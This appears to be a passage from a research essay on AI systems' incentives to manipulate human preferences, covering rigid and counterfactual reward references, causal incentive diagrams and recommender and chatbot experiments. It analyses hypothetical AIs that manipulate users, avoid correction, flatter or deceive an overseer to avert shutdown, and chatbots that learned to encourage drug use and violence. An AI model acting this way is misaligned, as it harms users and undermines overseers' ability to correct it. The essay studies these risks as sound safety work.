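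The envelope has a similar problem. If the programmer finds that the agent hasn't started, he may spend the hour repairing it and write nothing, because there is no working agent to write for. The designer has to describe a situation in which the system has no influence but people still have a reason to say what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defends the inaction policy as a theoretical tool but admits that it is difficult to define in practice. It recommends more caution about influence in settings where the policy is especially hard to define.

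The default must also be rigid with respect to the system's action. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* requires that the default values depend on nothing that the action affects. A designer might break this rule by defining the default as "whatever people who don't use the system want this year". If the system can influence those people through their friends or the news, it can change what the goal refers to, even though it never serves them.

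### Evidence about people who never existed

Once the system is running, nobody can interview people as they would have been without it. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, for a system to learn about them anyway, the process that produces the reward function must be stable and learnable, and must work the same way in the real world and the counterfactual one. This is plausible for a user who corrects a program in a predictable way, but much less plausible for a person's political opinions over ten years.

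*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* notes that, beyond a single step, experiments can determine the effects its method needs only with further assumptions. Suppose, for example, that people spend the afternoon in one of two moods, and their mood determines both which of two products they help to make and which one they want by evening. Half of them are in each mood whether or not the system speaks. The path-specific score for speaking combines the product from an afternoon when the system spoke with the wants from an afternoon when it was silent. Everyone therefore gets the product they would have wanted if speaking changes nobody's mood, and nobody does if it reverses everybody's. A randomised trial can't distinguish these two cases, because in both of them half the people in each group are in each mood.

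A company could withhold the system from a random group of users, which would show how preferences develop on average without it. That would not reveal what any particular user would have wanted, and the group would still talk to people who have the system.

Researchers in robotics estimate such individual counterfactuals by working backwards from what happened. *WhatIf* (2026) describes an earlier method that infers the hidden chance events behind an observed sequence, then replays the sequence with a different policy. Comparisons are less noisy because both versions share the same circumstances, but the method needs a correct causal simulator. *WhatIf* also describes a problem with learning from records of past behaviour. If whoever acted in the records could see something that the learner can't, the outcomes recorded after an action may differ from those that choosing it would cause. For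 example, if counsellors spoke mainly to people they could see were about to change their minds, a system that learned from their notes would overestimate how much talking changes people, and so misjudge how those people would have turned out if nobody had spoken to them.

A system with a correct model can still go wrong if it handles the counterfactual incorrectly. Commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose a laboratory switches its agent on every morning unless there has been a fire. An agent that conditions on being off will conclude that there was probably a fire, and will try to serve the wishes people would have after one. The designer should have it imagine the same ordinary morning with only the switch changed. This requires a model of what causes what, not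 just a record of which events tend to occur together.

### How the counterfactual ages

In the first hour with a capable system, the programmer and his counterfactual self are nearly the same man. After ten years, he may have a different job, different friends and opinions about inventions that his counterfactual self has no view on, because they would not exist without the system. Some of the people the system now serves would never have been born without it, because their parents would not have met. For such a person, "what she would have wanted without the system" raises a question Kripke left open, which is what a rigid designator refers to in a world where its object doesn't exist. An obstinately rigid designator would still refer to her, but she has no preferences in that world.

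The gap also makes the system ignore some corrections. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* observes that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the agent pushes a rock across the user's flower bed and the user changes the program to forbid it. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood beside the user all day, so the user would not have made the change. The construction filters out feedback like this, which responds to something the agent did.

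One response is to restart the counterfactual at each decision, so that the goal depends on what people would want from now on if the system took the default action. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* does this, and attributes an earlier method's weakness over several time steps partly to not restarting. That method moved recommenders between separate groups of users and let the groups drift apart. But restarting also means accepting whatever influence the system has already had. If side effects convert one in a hundred of the remaining X-lovers to iron each day, about 63 per cent of the original X-lovers will want iron after a hundred days, and the goal will have changed with them. A counterfactual that started on the first day would still refer to what they would have wanted without the system's influence.

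*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests keeping the counterfactual but letting people replace it. The agent plans as though its present learning process will stay in place and it will choose all its own future actions, so it has no reason to prevent a change. If the counterfactual causes trouble, the user can switch the agent to a process that follows the current program. The agent will be badly prepared for the switch because it didn't plan for one.

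## Finding the reasons to influence people that a fixed reference leaves in place

Suppose the designer has correctly tied the goal to what Yudkowsky's programmer wanted at noon on the first day. The AI knows that he weakly wanted X, and nothing it does can change what counts as achieving the goal. The AI may still gain by changing him, because he affects how much X there will be.

Suppose the AI needs a man's help to make 20 units of X. While he wants X only weakly, he works half-heartedly and the project has a 50% chance of success. If the AI makes him obsessed with X, the chance rises to 90%. The AI values X by his original desire, so 20 units are worth 20 in either case. Leaving him alone has an expected utility of 10, and making him obsessed has an expected utility of 18. The AI does better by changing him, even though his stronger desire adds nothing to the value of X.

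A system can have two reasons to change people. It might do so to change what counts as achieving its goal, or to achieve the goal as it already stands. A fixed reference removes only the first reason.

### Looking for paths that run through people

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a definition that covers both reasons. They say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when controlling that variable is a means to utility. Let $Z$ be the variable, $U$ the utility and $o$ what the agent has observed. Write $U_{Z_d}$ for the utility that would result if the agent acted as it does but $Z$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The agent has the incentive if, for every best policy $\pi^*$,

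$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_d}\mid o]\neq E_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

In other words, if the agent could choose its effect on $Z$ separately from all its other effects, the choice would change its expected utility. In the example, the best policy makes the programmer obsessed and has an expected utility of 18. If we keep the rest of that policy but set his desires to what they would have been had the AI left him alone, the expected utility drops to 10. The numbers differ, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on his desires. If his enthusiasm made no difference to the project, both numbers would be 10 and there would be no incentive.

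A designer can often check for this without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to the utility. Here is the test applied to the programmer's later desires:

| The goal refers to | Do his later desires affect the outcome? | Paths through his later desires |
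|---|---|---|
| His later desires | No | action → later desires → utility |
| His later desires | Yes | The path above, and action → later desires → outcome → utility |
| His desires at noon | No | None |
| His desires at noon | Yes | action → later desires → outcome → utility |

The incentive is absent only in the third row, where the man's desires have no effect on anything the AI's objective depends on. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* makes the same point about "delicate" variables in general. Leaving such a variable out of the reward function is not enough to prevent an incentive to influence it, because incentives arise when the variable interacts with the rest of the world.

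The diagram also helps explain how a fixed reference works in the cases where it does. Everitt and colleagues distinguish whether a variable is worth controlling from whether the agent can control it. The programmer's desires at noon are still worth controlling under a fixed reference, because the AI would score more if he had wanted something easier then. But the AI can't control them, because the fixed reference ties the utility to something in the past.

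Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it chooses affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine the clicks, so one causal path from posts to clicks runs through the opinions. The system might post things that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the score, but the system still has a reason to find posts that the original user would like. They suggest training the model on how people respond to each post when it appears alone, so that earlier posts don't influence the responses.

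This fixed reference passes the test because opinions in the diagram affect nothing else that matters to the score. Suppose we add that users who grow bored of a topic close the app, which limits how many posts the system can show them. Opinions now affect the number of posts, which affects the predicted clicks, so there is again a path through the user's opinions.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because a variable may have an arrow to the outcome and still have no effect on it, given the actual numbers. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. So if a path runs through people, we still have to calculate whether the AI has an incentive to influence them, and how strong it is.

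*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if there is a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to the agent's utility. This is the same graphical condition as in the test. An AI that makes the programmer obsessed so that he will produce more X meets this condition, even though its goal refers rigidly to what he wanted before.

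### Judging the future by the current reward function

Computer scientists had studied an idea similar to the fixed reference in agents that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$, an ordinary agent of this kind plans to maximise $\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function the agent has by then. It can raise the total by replacing its reward function with one that gives higher rewards. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the agent should instead maximise $\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, which scores every future state by the reward function it has at step $k$. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls this current-RF (reward function) optimisation and analyses its effects.

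The reference is fixed within each plan but changes between plans, because at the next step the agent will plan with $\Theta_{k+1}$. The agent's response depends on whether it takes its own future changes into account. In the world of rocks and diamonds described earlier, an agent that foresees the user's correction also foresees that its later self will stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user, keeps the faulty program and gathers rocks. It protects its existing reward function because its later actions determine how many rocks it gets, even though it has nothing to gain from a more generous one. This is the second reason for influence, applied to the agent itself.

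The alternative is an agent that plans as if its present reward function will guide all its future actions, much like the agent that lets people replace its counterfactual. This agent gathers diamonds and doesn't avoid the user, who corrects it in passing.

That is a good result, but it rests on two assumptions, so it does not show that judging by current preferences is enough. The reward function must be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does, and it must score states of the world, not reward functions. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption can fail even for a program, since an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Both assumptions usually fail if we replace the program with a person's preferences, because people act on their preferences without going through the AI, and many of them care about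 what they will come to want.

### A model in which the person can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* supplies a model with the person included. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The extended model, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, is the tuple

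$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ lets the system's action change the person along with the world.

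The same event can now get different scores from the same person, depending on when we ask, so the designer has to decide which scores count. Two of the objectives that the paper compares are

$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad U_{\text{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for. The *real-time reward* $U_{\text{RT}}$ scores each step by the state the person is in at that step. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement to collect clicks do roughly this, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The *initial reward* $U_{\text{IR}}$ scores every step by the state the person started in, and it is this model's version of a fixed reference. On one interpretation, developers who first learn a model of someone's preferences and then train a system against it are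 using the initial reward.

The paper measures influence against the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person.

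In the main example, the system can at each step show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state he scores each showing at −100, and he would want the system to stop even if he became a believer. As a believer he scores each showing at +100. If the system shows him theories at every step, the first showing scores −100 and each later one +100, for a real-time total of $100(H-2)$. In the table, leaving him in his natural state is worth an assumed 10 per step.

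| Steps | Theories at every step, real-time reward | Theories at every step, initial reward | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 100 |

Turning Bob into a believer is worthwhile for the AI under real-time reward if the horizon is three steps or longer, but never under initial reward. In this case the fixed reference removes the incentive to manipulate him, as its supporters hope.

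Real-time reward can favour an act that the person opposes in every state. In another example from the paper, a man in his original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In his influenced state he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. He always prefers inaction by 5 points, but he scores both options higher once influenced. Over three steps, the system therefore influences him twice and then does nothing, collecting 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving him alone. The initial reward avoids this too, because it scores every step as he would in his original state, in which he prefers inaction.

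### When influence pays in the long run

Theorem 1 of the same paper generalises from the examples. It covers cases with two cognitive states, the original $\theta_0$ and an influenced $\theta_1$, in a finite model where chance plays no part. The system can move the person from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ by a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the person can't go back. (Bob falls outside the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops.) Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, starting from $s$ and $\theta$. Let $s'$ be the situation just after the influence and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence. If some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$ satisfy

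$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_1)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares long-run average rewards. A system that influences the person as early as it can, and then follows $\pi$, takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward before it starts following $\pi$. Neither affects its long-run average, which is higher than that of every policy in $\Pi_0$ by more than $\epsilon$. Over a long enough run of $h$ steps, its total reward is therefore higher by more than $\epsilon h$.

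The paper states the theorem for real-time reward, but the theorem doesn't require the two reward functions to differ. If $R_{\theta_0}$ is used for both cognitive states, the real-time reward becomes the initial reward, and the theorem still applies. So a goal fixed to someone's original preferences also creates an influence incentive over a long enough horizon, whenever changing the person raises the long-run average *as judged by those original preferences*. If the programmer helps make 10 units of X a day as he is and 18 when obsessed, the extra 8 units a day will eventually make up for any fixed loss from making him obsessed.

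Shortening the horizon helps in such cases, but some influence increases reward immediately. The paper's example is clickbait, which readers enjoy at first before becoming disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait. With real-time reward and a longer horizon, the best policy is to show proper news until the last step, because the disappointment that clickbait causes would lower later rewards.

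With initial reward, the best policy is to show clickbait at every step. The reader enjoys clickbait at the start, and those initial preferences still determine the scores after the reader has stopped enjoying it. This keeps the system from gaining reward by changing the reader, but it also keeps the system from losing reward when the reader changes, and in this case that loss would have been a useful warning.

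### Holding people to where they started

The initial reward protected Bob because he disliked conspiracy theories when the system first encountered him. Suppose that somebody else had already made him a believer. Each showing would then earn +100 under the initial reward, so the best policy would be to show him theories forever. If he stopped believing by chance, the system would turn him back into a believer over his objections. Rigid designation doesn't prevent this, because "the preferences he actually has" would refer to preferences that someone manipulated him into.

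This is lock-in, where the system holds people to the preferences they had when the goal was fixed. Periodically relearning the reward function may not free Bob, because a believer will say that he wants more of the same. Lock-in can also happen to someone who was never manipulated. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's present preferences might encourage the unhealthy patterns of thought he now endorses, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

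An appendix to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes how lock-in could arise in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A human player and a robot fill pots with onions and deliver plates of soup. The player cares about the score and also has a preference between the two jobs, represented by a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Each onion is worth an extra $\theta$ to the player, and each plate an extra $1-\theta$. People come to like what they do, so delivering an onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1. A player who starts at $\theta = 0$ likes only plates. If the player wanders past the onions, they could drop one into a pot on the way back, which would help the score. A robot with the player's initial reward has a reason to block the way, because one onion would move $\theta$ to ½ and the player would start to favour a way of working that delivers fewer plates.

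The robot's goal is to get plates, and the player's tastes matter to that goal only because they determine how many plates the player will deliver.

### Getting what someone wanted by making him want something else

A fixed reference can also lead an AI to push people away from the preferences it refers to. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to encourage him to become a poet and then to keep encouraging him to remain one.

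The system's calculation uses only the ambitious Derek's scores, so the best policy would be the same if the −10 were −10,000. The initial reward can therefore lead to results that are arbitrarily bad by the real-time standard. One can argue about which Derek is right, since people do sometimes stand by a vocation that makes them miserable. But the later Derek no longer wants this life, and the system keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

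An agent that updates its reference to the person's current preferences at every step, as current-RF optimisation does, treats Derek better than one with a fixed reference. It encourages Derek while he is ambitious, but stops once he dislikes being a poet, because it then plans by his new preferences. Updating has a drawback in Bob's case, because if somebody else converted him, the same agent would accept the conversion and support it.

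A stranger example in the paper's appendix shows the second reason for influence more clearly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he scores his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can't make him drink, but it can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which the original Charlie scores at a perfect 0. The frightened Charlie scores it at −5, because he still misses his target and now worries about it too. Frightening him is therefore the best policy for the initial reward. Charlie is an unrealistic case, but plenty of people fall short of their aims by a predictable margin, and a system rewarded for getting them to their original aim can gain by inflating it.

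### Influence as a means and influence as a side effect

Charlie's new target is a means to the system's end, because the path from the action to the utility runs through it. Derek's dislike of poetry is a side effect, because the system is rewarded for his being a poet and would get the same reward if he enjoyed the life. The definition of an instrumental control incentive that Everitt and colleagues use deliberately excludes side effects. They note that there might be no such incentive on a variable even if every best policy affects it in the same way.

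*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines an influence incentive more broadly, so that both men count. The definition requires only that every best policy changes how the person develops, compared with inaction. The paper's example is an objective that rewards an agent for behaving as randomly as possible. Such an agent isn't trying to influence anyone, but if its random behaviour changes people in ways that inaction would not, the objective creates an influence incentive under the broad definition and no instrumental control incentive under the narrow one.

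A designer should choose between the definitions based on how harmful side effects are likely to be. The narrow one suits cases where only deliberate influence does much damage. The paper expresses doubt that many real settings are like that, and cites the simulated recommender in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* as evidence. That earlier paper also warns that a system may systematically influence a variable that is statistically related to its utility, even with no incentive to do so. The narrow test is easier to run because it needs only a diagram, but it catches Charlie's case and misses Derek's.

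### People who can get in the way

The most worrying reasons to influence people come from what people can do to the system. Suppose the programmer's AI needs a year to make 20 units of X, and there is a 30 per cent chance that he will change his mind during that year, for reasons of his own, and switch it off. The goal still refers to what he wanted at noon, so the AI's expected utility is 0.7 × 20 = 14. If it can reduce the chance to 5 per cent by flattering his original taste and keeping him away from people who disagree, its expected utility rises to 19. Any fixed goal that takes time to achieve can create this incentive, and the incentive grows with the chance that people will stop agreeing with the goal.

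The device from current-RF optimisation has the AI plan as though it will choose all its own future actions, so it ignores the possibility that someone will turn it off. Its expected utility is then 20 with or without the flattery, and the switch gives it no reason to flatter the programmer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces the idea to earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. But the device covers only interference with the AI's own actions. The programmer could also sell the machinery or persuade a supplier to stop deliveries, which would leave the AI free to act but with nothing to work on. An AI that takes this into account still benefits from keeping his support.

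A path-specific objective goes further, because it evaluates every action as though his preferences would take their default course. The AI then expects a 30 per cent chance of trouble whatever it says to him, so flattery gains it nothing. It could still gain by locking him out of the building, which would limit how he can act on his preferences without changing them, or by telling him that the project had already ended. To remove these incentives, the designer also has to treat his beliefs and his freedom to act as delicate, which adds them to the list of things the AI must not plan to use.

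### Preferences against being manipulated

A good reply to all of this is that most people prefer not to be manipulated. An AI whose goal referred to all the programmer's preferences, and not just to his taste for X, would therefore have a reason not to manipulate him. On this view, the examples show only what happens when a designer leaves out some of what a person wants.

Bob's case supports the reply and shows that it depends on a fixed reference. In his natural state, Bob scores each showing at −100. With the initial reward, this objection counts in full at every step. With real-time reward, it counts only once, and the believer's scores are used after that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers letting the natural Bob state a bigger objection when the horizon is longer, so that influencing him is never optimal. But the believer could then raise his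 scores in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other indefinitely. This can't happen if only the natural Bob's scores count.

The protection this preference gives depends on its strength. Making the programmer obsessed raised the AI's expected utility from 10 to 18. If he minds being manipulated enough to cancel 12 units of utility, the AI leaves him alone. If he minds only enough to cancel 3, the AI manipulates him, because it still ends up with 15. The gain also grows with the stakes, even if his objection does not. With a project ten times as valuable, the gain is 80, and an objection of 12 does not stop the AI. The same thing happens if the AI serves a thousand people who all want X and only one of them stands in the way.

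It also matters whether the loss from manipulation occurs once or every day. Suppose he objects to the act of manipulation itself, a one-time loss of 500, and that his obsession then yields 8 extra units of X a day. The AI comes out ahead from the sixty-third day. This again follows from Theorem 1, because a one-time loss disappears from the long-run average, however large it is. If he instead objects to every day of living as a manipulated man, the loss recurs daily, and anything above 8 a day is enough to deter the AI. A designer would need to know which objection a person has, but few people could say.

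Some people have no such preference, or have one that doesn't cover the case. The Bob who was already a believer welcomes more theories. Derek might be grateful for the encouragement, and nothing he had objected to would have caused his later misery. Someone who firmly objects to lies and drugs may have no opinion about an assistant that chooses which true facts to mention first. The preference is also hard to learn from behaviour, because people complain only about the manipulation they notice. A system that learns from complaints will therefore underestimate how much they mind the manipulation they miss.

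Writing the preference into the goal creates another difficulty. In the dynamic-reward model, reward functions score states and actions but can't directly score the change from one cognitive state to another. The paper suggests allowing this, which would let people express preferences about how their preferences change. Suppose the programmer's preference is "I want to go on wanting what I want now". His later desires then affect the utility directly, so the diagram again has a path from the action through his later desires to the utility. The AI can no longer gain by making him want iron, but it can gain by preventing him from changing his mind, even for a good reason.

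The designer can avoid this by making the preference about the system's conduct, as in "I don't want this system to steer me". The penalty then depends on what the AI does, not on what the programmer ends up wanting, so the AI gains nothing by keeping his wants from changing. But the goal then needs a definition of steering that allows honest advice, and Byrnes looked for one and could not find it.

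A stricter option is to forbid influence instead of penalizing it, so that no gain can justify it. The paper examines an objective that permits only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop as they would under inaction. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this objective yields is to do nothing.

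## Telling which reading a trained system has learned

The calculations so far assume that a designer writes a goal such as $u(\theta_0,x)$ and the AI maximises it. But a trained system picks up any goal it has while developers adjust its neural network until its behaviour earns high scores. Even if a developer words the intended goal rigidly and scores every example by it, only the scores affect the network.

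Suppose the developer intends an AI to serve whatever Yudkowsky's programmer wants when a task begins. The table shows what the AI would do under three goals it might have learned.

| Situation | Serve what he wants at the start | Serve what he wants at the end | Serve what he would have wanted without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants X throughout | Makes X | Makes X | Makes X |
| He comes to want iron for his own reasons | Makes X | Makes iron | Makes iron |
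| He would go on wanting X, but the AI can make him want iron | Makes X | Makes him want iron, then makes iron | Makes X |

If the person the AI learns from wants X throughout every training task, an AI with any of the three goals gets a perfect score, so the scores are no reason to expect one goal over another. When he changes his mind for his own reasons, only an AI that serves his starting preferences keeps making X, so such tasks can identify it. Tasks in which the AI can change his mind identify an AI that serves his final preferences, because only that AI manipulates him.

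A few such tasks may not be enough. Suppose one task in a thousand gives the AI a chance to change him, and the developer scores every task by his starting preferences, so X is worth 20 and iron is worth nothing. An AI that serves his final preferences averages 19.98 per task, while an AI with the intended goal averages 20. Noise in training can easily hide a difference that small.

Adding more of these tasks can backfire. If the developer asks the programmer at the end of each task how well the AI did, an AI that made him crave iron scores 60 and one that left him alone scores 20. Training then teaches the AI to manipulate him. The extra tasks help only if the developer recorded what the programmer wanted before the AI acted and scores the AI against that record.

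### Objectives a system contains and objectives it points to

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes the general problem for trained systems that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. In its example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose objective is button presses and one whose objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, which is a clue in the training data. But training selects systems by what they do, so it does not distinguish between two that behave the same way.

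One remedy in the paper is to search for training situations in which the intended objective and a simpler alternative conflict. But according to the paper, ruling out every simpler alternative gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complex, and people's preferences are about as complex as objectives get.

Experiments confirm that when two goals fit an agent's training, the agent can learn the wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked that such failures are not simply incompetence. Its agents performed well on levels where the same actions served both the intended goal and a proxy goal. On levels where the two goals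 required different actions, agents that scored poorly on the intended goal scored well on the proxy, although the researchers had never used the proxy in training.

A system's skill also does not reveal its goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it remains capable when the environment changes. That proof takes the agent's utility function as given. So even if a system could predict exactly how a conversation will change a user, we could not tell from that skill whose preferences it serves.

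*Risks from Learned Optimization* also separates two ways in which a system can come to pursue the intended objective. Training may build the objective into the system, or the system may learn about the objective as a fact about the world and acquire a goal that points to that fact. This resembles the earlier choice between storing a man's ranking of outcomes and storing a query about it. A system that contains the ranking will keep it however the man changes. If the system's goal is a pointer, it may point to "what this user wanted at the start" or to "what this user wants", and what the second refers to changes whenever the user does.

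A chatbot with millions of users cannot contain a separate preference ranking for each, so if it serves their preferences at all, its goal probably refers to "this user's preferences" rather than listing them. Such a goal is more like the character of a word in Kaplan's theory, a rule that picks out someone's preferences in each conversation. "What this user wanted when the conversation began" is one such rule. It is rigid within a conversation, but the next conversation starts with whatever preferences the last one left behind. A system that remembers its users and aims for a high total of satisfied preferences over many conversations could therefore gain by changing a user's preferences in one conversation so that they are easier to satisfy in the next.

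The paper predicts that training will favour objectives that are short to describe and quick to compute. This may count slightly against the rigid reading, because the latest messages are often enough to work out what a user wants now, while working out what she wanted before the system spoke also requires a record of that moment. But this is a guess about how networks learn, and a network might learn either rule easily.

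### What common training methods reward

Once people's preferences change during training, the scores favour one reading, and which one depends largely on when people give their judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses this to classify common methods.

| Training method | Whose judgement sets the score | Preferences it rewards the system for serving |
|---|---|---|
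| A recommender learns by reinforcement to collect clicks | The user at each click | Those the user has at each step |
| A user rates a whole conversation once it is over | The user after the conversation | Those the user has at the end |
| Annotators compare finished answers from a language model | The annotator after reading | Those the annotator has at the end, or at a single step |
| Developers first learn a model of a user's preferences, then train a system against it over long simulated conversations | The user before the conversations | Those the user has at the start |

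Feedback after the fact corresponds to an objective that the paper calls *final reward*:

$$U_{\text{FR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Final reward scores every step by the person's state of mind at the end. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives the system more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward, which scores each step as it happens. When the system showed Bob one conspiracy theory, real-time reward scored that step at −100 because he was not yet a believer. Final reward scores it at +100 because he is a believer by the end. Converting him is therefore worthwhile even over a single step, whereas under real-time reward it took three.

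The third row of the table covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements. Its classification depends on what the analyst counts as a step, although the trained system is the same either way. If each fragment of text is a step, the annotator judges the whole answer in the state of mind that reading it has produced, so the method resembles final reward. If each turn of the conversation is a step, the method looks only one step ahead, and the paper classes it as "myopic".

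A system can also be less short-sighted than its code suggests. The paper considers a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watching time for the rest of the session, without planning beyond that video. But it learns to predict watching time from sessions in which earlier versions of the recommender chose the later videos. Each round of retraining improves the predictions and therefore the choices, which is how reinforcement learning improves a policy. Given accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up behaving like one that plans for the whole session. A developer who relied on short-sightedness to prevent manipulation would then lose that protection, even though the planning code hadn't changed.

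The classification rests on three idealised assumptions:

- what the system observes is enough to reveal the person's state of mind;
- people in the same state of mind change in the same ways;
- training covers the people and situations that the system will meet later.

Real training data violate all of these to some degree. The learned reward function then mixes the judgements of many people in many moods, and may match nobody's preferences. According to the paper, such a mixture would probably create incentives for influence too, and the paper's neat categories probably make the methods look better than they are.

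Who gives the feedback also matters. Annotators usually judge conversations they took no part in, and a system trained on their judgements has a direct incentive to influence them rather than the users. Its incentives to influence users may then be quite different.

Only the fourth method rewards the rigid reading, and only if learning the model of someone's preferences does not change those preferences. Even then, what training rewards may differ from what the system learns. If the simulated users never change their minds, the system could still learn to serve whatever users come to want, and its scores would be no lower.

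### Recommenders that changed their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes the researchers could read directly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users with certain other tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

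Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. They also trained a third recommender whose reward weighted all three scores equally. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated interactions.

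| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned for the long run scored highest by the tastes its users came to have, but slightly below zero by their original tastes. The recommender with the combined reward scored about 2 points lower on engagement and about 6 points higher by users' original tastes. It did almost as well when the researchers trained it on a model of users learned from past clicks, scoring 5.48 by current tastes and 5.61 by original ones. This matters in practice because companies can't observe their users' tastes directly.

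This experiment comes closer than most to separating the two readings, but it does not show which goal a system learns when both earn equal reward. The users changed throughout training, and the reward followed their current tastes, so training openly favoured a recommender that changed those tastes. The experiment therefore shows that a system will learn to change people when doing so earns more reward. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would lead the system to act on its incentive, and that other settings may not have this property.

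### Language models trained on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran similar experiments with chatbots. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which also gave ratings. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the conversations with high ratings and away from those with low ones. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings.

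Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence when they wanted encouragement, and it told users with extreme political views that they were right. In these cases it served desires the users already had, so they provide little evidence about whether it would change a user's desires.

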